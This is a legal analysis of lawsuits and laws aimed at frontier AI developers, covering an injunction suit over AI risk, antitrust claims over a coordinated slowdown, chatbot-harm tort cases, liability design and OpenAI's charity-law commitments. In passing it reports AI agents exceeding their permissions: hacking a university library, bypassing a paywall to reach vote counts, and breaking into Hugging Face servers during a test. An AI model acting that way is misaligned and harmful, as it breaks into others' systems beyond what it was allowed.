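Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own leaders. It quotes Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

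These statements vary in value as evidence. Amodei's figure covers many bad outcomes, not only extinction. The complaint also uses Sam Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, but Tamlyn Hunt concedes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking. A better source is the document Anthropic filed with securities regulators two days before the suit, in which it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so Anthropic can't easily dismiss the warning as a careless remark.

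### Have the groups lost money or property?

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers exploited this by suing small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state attorney general, who sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did, doesn't have to meet this requirement.

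The groups' main precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The health insurer Aetna had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding. California's Supreme Court held that diverting staff time in this way can count as losing money or property. The organisation must have spent the resources to protect a genuine mission it already had, and the spending must be separate from the cost of suing.

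Irreplaceable says it shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The amount can be small. If it moved an employee who earns $60,000 a year to this work for a month, the $5,000 of lost labour would be enough, provided the other conditions hold. One plaintiff with standing would probably be enough for the case to continue.

The developers can reply that Aetna's policy specifically threatened the doctors the association served, whereas the nonprofits chose to campaign about a whole technology. They can also ask which spending each company caused. If Irreplaceable would have done the same work because of OpenAI alone, Meta may not have caused its loss. A group founded to work on AI safety has a further difficulty, because its campaign may not have diverted its resources from other work.

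The developers can also cite *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that a group can't create standing in federal court by spending money to oppose something. Proposition 64's injury requirement comes from federal law, so the developers could argue that California should now follow that decision. But a San Francisco trial judge has to apply *Aetna* until California's Supreme Court changes it. The groups therefore have a reasonable chance of establishing standing if they kept good records of their spending.

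### Is it unlawful or unfair to build a more capable model?

The groups also have to identify an unlawful or unfair business practice. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. No California statute bans superintelligence or self-improving AI, so the groups argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

Hacking is the easiest of the five practices to connect to an existing law, because computer crime statutes ban unauthorised access. The complaint cites incidents such as OpenAI agents trying to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and Claude bypassing a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. But computer crime statutes generally require intent. The Hugging Face intrusion also fits poorly, because it came from an internal test and the complaint objects to *deploying* systems that hack. The other three defendants will ask what they did wrong, because the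 specific incidents in the complaint's introduction all involve OpenAI or Anthropic.

Proving that the hacking was unlawful would also not justify the whole injunction, because a judge could order the companies to keep their agents out of other people's computers without stopping them from training better models.

The ban on unfair practices is more flexible. California's courts haven't settled on one definition of "unfair" for cases like this, but some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Advocacy groups can argue that even a modest chance of killing everyone outweighs any commercial benefit.

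Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict aircraft or medicines perfectly either, but society manages their risks and allows their use. The groups could answer that aircraft and medicines need a regulator's approval before sale and AI models don't.

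Developers can also argue that California has already decided how to regulate them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing unreasonably risky models, then signed SB 53. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), courts can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that legislators have clearly permitted. But the decision also helps the groups, because it distinguishes permitting an activity from merely failing to ban it. SB 53 doesn't permit developers to train whatever they like, and it leaves their duties under other laws in place.

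### Can private groups sue over a public nuisance?

California lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, which normally means the injury must differ in kind from the public's, not just in severity. Everyone would share a risk of human extinction, so advocacy groups would struggle to meet this requirement in an ordinary nuisance suit.

They are trying to avoid it by suing under the Unfair Competition Law and using nuisance only to show that the practices are unlawful. *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998) gives this approach some support. In that case, California's Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue a supermarket chain under the Unfair Competition Law for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although the underlying criminal law didn't let private parties sue.

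The developers can respond that the nuisance statute is different. It lets private people sue if they have a special injury "but not otherwise", and courts don't let plaintiffs escape an absolute bar by relabelling a claim. If the judge agrees, the groups could argue that their diverted staff time is a special injury. That argument is weak, because anyone could then qualify by spending money on a campaign.

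A company that AI agents had broken into would be a much better plaintiff. Hugging Face, for example, had to clean up its own servers, an expense the general public didn't bear. Adding such a victim would help with both nuisance and lost money, but it would have to be willing to sue companies it might depend on for business. Its injury would support an order against the developer responsible better than one against all five.

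### Getting an order before trial

A trial could be years away, and the developers would have released many more models by then. To stop development before trial, the groups would need a preliminary injunction, which requires a separate motion. They do not appear to have filed one.

A California judge weighs both how likely the plaintiffs are to win at trial and whether they would suffer more from waiting than the defendants would from an order. Very serious harm can make up for a weaker case, but not for one with no real chance of success.

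This test suits the groups in some ways, because nobody can reverse a catastrophe and the order would leave existing products and most of the companies' revenue in place. But the groups would have to show that serious harm is likely before trial, and executives' estimates don't include when a disaster would happen or which company would cause it. The developers would say their losses are certain, because competitors outside the case, including those in China, could keep working.

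An advocacy group might also be unable to afford a preliminary injunction. California requires most plaintiffs who win one to post a bond, which compensates the defendants if the court later decides they should have been free to act. If a delay would cost each of the five developers $1 billion, the judge could set the bond at $5 billion, more than a nonprofit could raise. The attorney general doesn't have to post a bond, which is another reason for advocates to prefer that he seek the injunction.

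The same San Francisco court has acted quickly on a narrow request. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to keep him off OpenAI's products. On 13 April, within days of the application, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

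That order protected an identifiable person from an identifiable danger, and it placed almost no burden on OpenAI because the company had already suspended the account. The nonprofits are asking the court for a very different order.

### Would a judge supervise a whole industry?

Even a judge who accepted every other argument might hesitate to take charge of AI development. The proposed order depends on whether a new system is "more capable" than an old one, and there is no agreed way to measure that. A new model might be better at programming but worse at medicine. An update that made a model better at recognising malicious requests might also make it better at other tasks. Someone would have to settle disputes over such cases for five companies, probably for years.

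California's courts can decline to hear an unfair competition claim if deciding it would require them to set complex economic policy or do an agency's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court declined on this basis to decide whether nursing homes had enough nurses. The developers would argue that overseeing frontier AI is far harder than judging nurse staffing. They could add that the White House has its own approach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed its September accord, which calls for companies to commission outside safety checks.

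The groups can point out that courts don't always step aside. In 2012, another California appeals court let a similar case about nursing home staffing go ahead. The accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes, so a judge who deferred to it would leave the companies to regulate themselves. The groups could also make the order easier to supervise by asking the judge to limit training compute instead of capability, or to appoint an independent expert.

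A dispute over genetic engineering in the 1980s suggests how far a court might go. The Foundation on Economic Trends, an advocacy group, asked a federal judge to stop University of California scientists from spraying genetically modified bacteria on a potato field. The judge blocked the experiment in 1984. An appeals court upheld that order the following year but cancelled a broader one barring the government from approving any other experiments of this kind. The scientists ran their test in 1987.

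The foundation won because federal law required the government to study the experiment's environmental effects before approving it, and the study was inadequate. No comparable law requires a study before a private company trains a model. The precedent still suggests that a judge would be more willing to halt a particular experiment until someone checked it than to freeze a field of research. An order to stop testing hacking agents until an outside expert confirmed they were isolated would be much narrower than the one the nonprofits want, and it would address the incidents that have already happened.

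Any broad order would also face the free-speech and interstate commerce objections that developers can raise against state rules. The court might have particular trouble restricting what SpaceX, which is headquartered in Texas, does outside California.

### Why a federal court would be harder

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to fix it.

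Hunt's case against OpenAI failed this test. Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI. In May 2025 he asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed, including devoting 20% of its resources to safety research. He represented himself, and his claims included public nuisance and product liability.

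The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on 17 September 2025. Hunt had warned that AI "could" eliminate jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, but federal law requires a future injury to be "certainly impending". He had not shown that he would be harmed differently from other residents, and his expertise in AI safety did not count as an injury.

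The judge also doubted that the order would help, since other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii. She let Hunt revise most of his claims, and by October OpenAI was again arguing that possible future harms were not an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

OpenAI had also argued that AI regulation is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The judge didn't rule on that argument, but she quoted a California federal judge who had told the plaintiffs in another suit about AI's risks to humanity that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting."

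The same Hawaii court had earlier dismissed a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe that the plaintiffs feared would create a black hole. In 2010 an appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. Plaintiffs in an AI case have better evidence, because AI developers say their own technology might be dangerous, while physicists denied that the collider was. But a federal judge could accept that a risk is real and still find that it is neither imminent nor personal to the plaintiff.

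The nonprofits would have some advantages over Hunt in federal court. They are suing five developers, so an order would do more to reduce the risk, and they can cite real break-ins instead of predictions. Their main difficulty would be that the break-ins injured other people. Their diverted staff time might be enough under California law, but probably not under *Hippocratic Medicine*.

The developers may therefore want to move the case to federal court. That would be difficult, because the claim is based on state law and most of the defendants have their headquarters in California. Even if they succeeded and then proved that the groups lacked federal standing, the federal court would normally send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

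### Can developers agree to slow down?

Another lawsuit accuses developers of agreeing to develop AI too slowly. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, which is a more ordinary injury than Hunt's.

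Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the alleged agreement took shape mainly on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the case as a challenge to this public agreement. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

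The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers first have to prove an agreement. Public support for an idea isn't necessarily a commitment to act on it, and the companies will say that nobody promised to delay a particular model. The subscribers might point to OpenAI's training pause two weeks later, but the incidents on government websites are a better explanation for the pause.

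If developers agreed to pause, safety might not excuse the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a pause protects people who never bought their products, but they would still be asking a court to let rivals decide among themselves how much to compete.

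The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that private, self-serving agreements are a dangerous way to control AI safety. His concern has some precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could similarly agree on a pace that suited them and present it as responsible.

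But an antitrust rule that stops rivals from pausing together can make each of them less willing to pause alone, for fear of falling behind. The best solution is government involvement. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and suggested that the government mediate "or at least enable" talks between laboratories. The subscribers don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

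| What developers do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | Very low | There is no agreement with a competitor |
| Several jointly ask the government to impose a slowdown | Very low | The Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying |
| Several share details of security incidents | Usually low | Sharing can improve safety without limiting competition, if they leave out prices and product plans |
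| Several adopt common safety tests | Moderate | Courts weigh the benefits against any loss of competition |
| Several agree not to train more capable models | High | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy |
| All obey a statute that requires a pause | Very low | The government, not the companies, made the decision |

An informal assurance from the Justice Department would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and they can recover three times their losses. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Applying it to a training pause would be new and would need the president's support.

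Antitrust law could complicate a victory for the nonprofits. If a judge ordered the five developers to stop, they would have a strong defence against a conspiracy claim. But if they settled by promising each other to freeze development, their subscribers could argue that the settlement was an illegal agreement. It would be safer for each developer to settle separately, making its own promises to the nonprofits.

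## Do damages suits push developers to be safer?

Damages suits have probably hastened some safeguards for chatbot users, especially children, but they put much less pressure on developers to prevent a catastrophe. No American court appears to have ordered an AI developer to pay damages for a chatbot's role in a death. The best-known case settled before trial, and dozens of suits against OpenAI were still at an early stage in December 2026. After a catastrophe, a developer would run out of money long before it had compensated the victims.

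### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it by leaving out a reasonable precaution, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Judges often assess a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would have prevented. If a $1 million filter would have cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%, it would have prevented $3 million of harm on average, so a developer that left it out was probably careless.

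Under product liability, the plaintiff must prove a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, but may not have to prove carelessness. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps people suing over language models, whose workings outsiders can't easily examine. But product liability doesn't cover services, and courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products.

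Causation is often the hardest part of a suicide case, because the developer can point to an earlier illness or to the person's own decisions. Chat logs give families unusually detailed evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what the person would have done without it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father said that two terms linked to the boy's final ideas came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT.

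Whether a suit succeeds also depends on the kind of harm. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued over the July break-in, and a suit would raise different problems. Causation would be fairly simple to prove, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could argue that a careful laboratory would have isolated them better. But product liability would hardly apply to an internal test, and many courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses such as staff time.

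### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

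Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. This objection is stronger against a claim that the chatbot was too affectionate, which a jury can't assess without reading its messages, than against a claim about missing age checks.

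Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. It compared the case to earlier failed suits over music, films and video games, in a passage quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech, and the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

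Conway also found that Character Technologies had a duty of care, because releasing its app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She let the claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component, the underlying model, and had knowingly helped Character Technologies. Goldman worries that this could make any model supplier liable for other companies' apps. That reach would be useful to safety advocates, since frontier developers sell many other businesses access to their models. But Garcia alleged an unusually close relationship between the two companies, in which Google had built the original model and provided specialised computing.

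In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury or appeals court reviewed Conway's conclusions, and other judges don't have to follow them. Her ruling did not address Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both product liability and negligence. They say OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If true, this would help prove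 a breach by showing that a safer design was available. OpenAI responded that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

In February 2026 a California judge grouped Raine with similar cases and paused challenges to the complaints (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 in litigation that could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more on 14 October and expected them to join the others (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The judge does not appear to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is speech or whether Section 230 applies.

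OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the court agreed, that would be decisive, according to the National Law Review. Such a ruling would end the product liability claims, but not necessarily the negligence claims. In California's litigation over social media addiction, a judge ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

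Other suits concern violence against third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss the estate's lawsuit in favour of a similar case in state court, Courthouse News reports. The ruling addressed only which court should hear the claims.

Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits the same month. They say OpenAI should have warned the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence, according to Michigan Public (2026). The families can cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI could reply that it has no therapist-patient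 relationship with its users.

In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge cases because OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account before the attack. Basing liability on what a developer knew could give developers a reason to monitor less, unless courts also penalise those that fail to look for obvious dangers.

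| Case | Is it a product? | Is the output protected speech? | Does Section 230 apply? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Yes, for claims about the app's design | Left open | Not addressed | Settled |
| *Raine* and the grouped suits | No ruling reported | No ruling reported | No ruling reported | Pending in San Francisco |
| Federal suits over killings | No ruling reported | No ruling reported | No ruling reported | Pending |
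| Social media addiction suits in California | No | The First Amendment did not bar the negligence claims | It did not bar the negligence claims | Jury verdict against Meta and YouTube; many other cases pending |

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's developer?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, for example, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so its developer looks more like the user than like Meta. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't protect a chatbot's output.

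Developers have better arguments in some situations, such as when a chatbot only quotes a defamatory web page or a user tricks it into producing something illegal. Jess Miers, a law professor quoted by Reason, thinks it is hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. But the statute treats anyone who helped create the information, even in part, as its provider. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court in *Bouck*, a social media advertising case, accepted at an early stage that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful content.

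Plaintiffs can also avoid some of the dispute by suing over a developer's design choices instead of its chatbot's words. A developer may not need immunity to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 in a suit over false statements ChatGPT made about a radio host. The court relied on the company's disclaimers and its extensive work to reduce such errors, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to invest in accuracy, but also to add disclaimers, which are much cheaper.

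Google has had less success in a similar case. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue the company over its chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal (2026).

### Which products changed after a lawsuit?

Character.AI announced suicide prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. In November 2025, after more families had sued, the company, which had many teenage users, stopped letting anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

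On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. By June 2026 it was also adding a tool to estimate users' ages, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*.

The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but it's unclear how much. Neither company could have built new safeguards in a day, so the same-day announcements presumably drew on earlier work. The later changes also came while journalists, legislators and the FTC were asking about children's use of chatbots, and state attorneys general have since brought their own cases.

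The money at stake is still modest for OpenAI. If 50 families each won $10 million, the $500 million total would be about two weeks of the company's reported 2025 revenue of $13 billion. Bad publicity and the release of internal documents may worry OpenAI more than the damages.

### Making developers pay for risk

The economic case for liability is that it makes a developer count other people's losses as its own. Suppose better isolation for a dangerous model costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. If the developer would not have to pay for the accident, it saves money by skipping the isolation. If it would have to pay in full, the isolation lowers its expected liability by $40 million, so it gains by spending the $20 million.

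Liability also has an advantage over detailed regulation, because officials don't have to know in advance which precautions work best. The developer usually knows more and can choose the cheapest effective ones. But the incentive depends on how likely victims are to discover the cause, sue and win. If they have a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected saving from isolation falls to $20 million and it no longer has a financial reason to act.

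A more serious problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $10 billion. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can pay at most that much, so its expected bill is only $1 billion. A safeguard that cost $3 billion and removed the risk would benefit society by $7 billion overall but leave the company $2 billion worse off.

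Smaller companies have even less to lose. A start-up worth $10 billion would face an expected bill of $10 million for the same risk. A large company might also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes let victims pursue the parent. In the worst case, human extinction, no one would survive to bring a suit.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken, so that the developer would pay while it still had the money.

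In the example above, ordinary damages leave $9 billion of the $10 billion expected loss uncovered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a smaller accident reveals the same danger first and leads to a successful lawsuit. A punitive award of $90 billion in that lawsuit would add $9 billion to the developer's expected liability. The company could pay the award, and it would have reason to spend up to the full $10 billion on prevention.

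Such a rule might cover an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, if a court found that the intrusion revealed a risk of something much worse. But if the victim had lost $10 million, a $90 billion award would be 9,000 times its loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It has allowed courts to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but it has not approved a ratio anywhere near 9,000 to 1. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them without such conduct, so legislators would probably have to change the law.

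Courts would also struggle to set the amount of damages. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, awards based on their estimates would differ by a factor of about 100, and courts have no accepted way to choose between them. The prospect of a huge award could lead developers to hide near misses, although a legislature could reduce awards for prompt disclosure and increase them for concealment. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents coming first, because if a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier harm to punish.

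### Insurance and strict liability

Weil also supports requiring developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer that might have to pay $100 billion would have good reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge careless developers more. Victims could also recover more than the developer could pay from its own assets.

But insurers have little past data for setting prices, and Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. A compulsory scheme like the nuclear industry's might cover only a small part of such a loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it. Together, these provide about $16 billion, less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. The act also limits the industry's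 liability to roughly that amount, and AI developers might want the same concession.

Strict liability would make a developer pay for certain accidents even if it had been careful. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and Weil wants them to extend it to some advanced AI. Under negligence law, a developer that takes every precaution a court expects pays nothing for any harm that still occurs. Strict liability would make it consider that remaining risk too, including when deciding whether to build the model at all. But it would not increase the amount a bankrupt company could pay.

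The main objection to strict liability is that it could make developers pay for other people's choices. Carmakers don't usually compensate the victims of drunk drivers, and a software company doesn't usually pay when someone uses its program to forge a document. Developers also receive only part of the benefit of their products, so charging them for all the harm could discourage useful ones. A narrower rule could address much of these objections by covering only accidents in which a model acted against the wishes of both its developer and its user.

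### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products in federal law, settling the dispute over whether they are. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. Developers could not use contracts to escape liability, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it would do little for someone injured by a model that was never released.

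California has already widened liability in smaller ways. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. SB 243, which took effect the same day, requires safeguards for companion chatbots and lets people injured by violations sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Other legislators want to protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many suits over errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided the developers published details of how the tools worked. Supporters say a professional who understands a tool's limits is better able to catch its mistakes. That reasoning doesn't apply when an autonomous agent injures a bystander.

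An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published its safety plans and reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have passed, and Illinois enacted the audit requirements in SB 315 instead.

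The argument for such a shield is that it gives developers legal certainty in return for openness about their safety work. But a merely careless developer with adequate paperwork would have owed damages for a smaller accident and nothing for a catastrophe. In the earlier example, its expected damages for the catastrophe would have fallen from $1 billion to zero.

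## Can charity, company or securities law hold a developer to its safety promises?

These laws can hold a developer to some of its safety promises, but they can be used mainly by attorneys general and investors, not the public. Because a charity controls OpenAI, two state attorneys general were able to extract safety commitments from it in 2025. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, so it could owe investors money if it misled them about safety. But securities law doesn't stop a developer from taking a risk that it has honestly described.

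### Who can enforce a charity's purpose?

A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to sue for themselves, so the law relies mainly on state attorneys general to enforce that purpose. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2015, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

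Other people can sue only in narrow cases. In California, a charity's directors and officers can sue, as can people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. A donor who attached conditions to a gift may qualify. In 2005, for example, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over the $1 million it had given to UCLA's fundraising arm for a professorship in surgery, because the foundation had specified how to use the money. An outsider can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, but the attorney general can refuse.

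These limits protect charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes their decisions, but they also make enforcement depend heavily on officials who supervise thousands of other charities.

### What OpenAI promised in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer control the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review two months earlier, and California's Rob Bonta was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. After further negotiations, both attorneys general said in October that they would not object to the revised plan.

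Delaware says the two attorneys general prompted the change. Outside groups had also campaigned against the plan, including the EyesOnOpenAI coalition and Not For Private Gain, which was run by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups. Not For Private Gain published its first open letter in April, shortly before OpenAI changed course. The letter can't have prompted the Delaware review, which had begun six months earlier, but the campaign gave the officials legal arguments and public support for demanding more.

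The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains these commitments, among others:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
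- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
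- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission.

Delaware secured similar terms. Disputes over the California agreement go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. If OpenAI breaks a term, the state can sue without also proving that the directors betrayed the charity's purpose.

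Some terms are much easier to enforce than others. Anyone can check whether the committee's chair sits on a board that the terms prohibit, but deciding whether the committee should have halted a release requires judgement, and courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves and acted honestly. To overcome that deference, an attorney general would need evidence such as an email in which directors approved a model to meet a launch date despite a serious warning.

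The committee's strongest explicit power also applies only to releases. The committee oversees development too, so it could presumably demand more secure test environments. But the agreement doesn't mention halting training or internal tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### How independent is the nonprofit?

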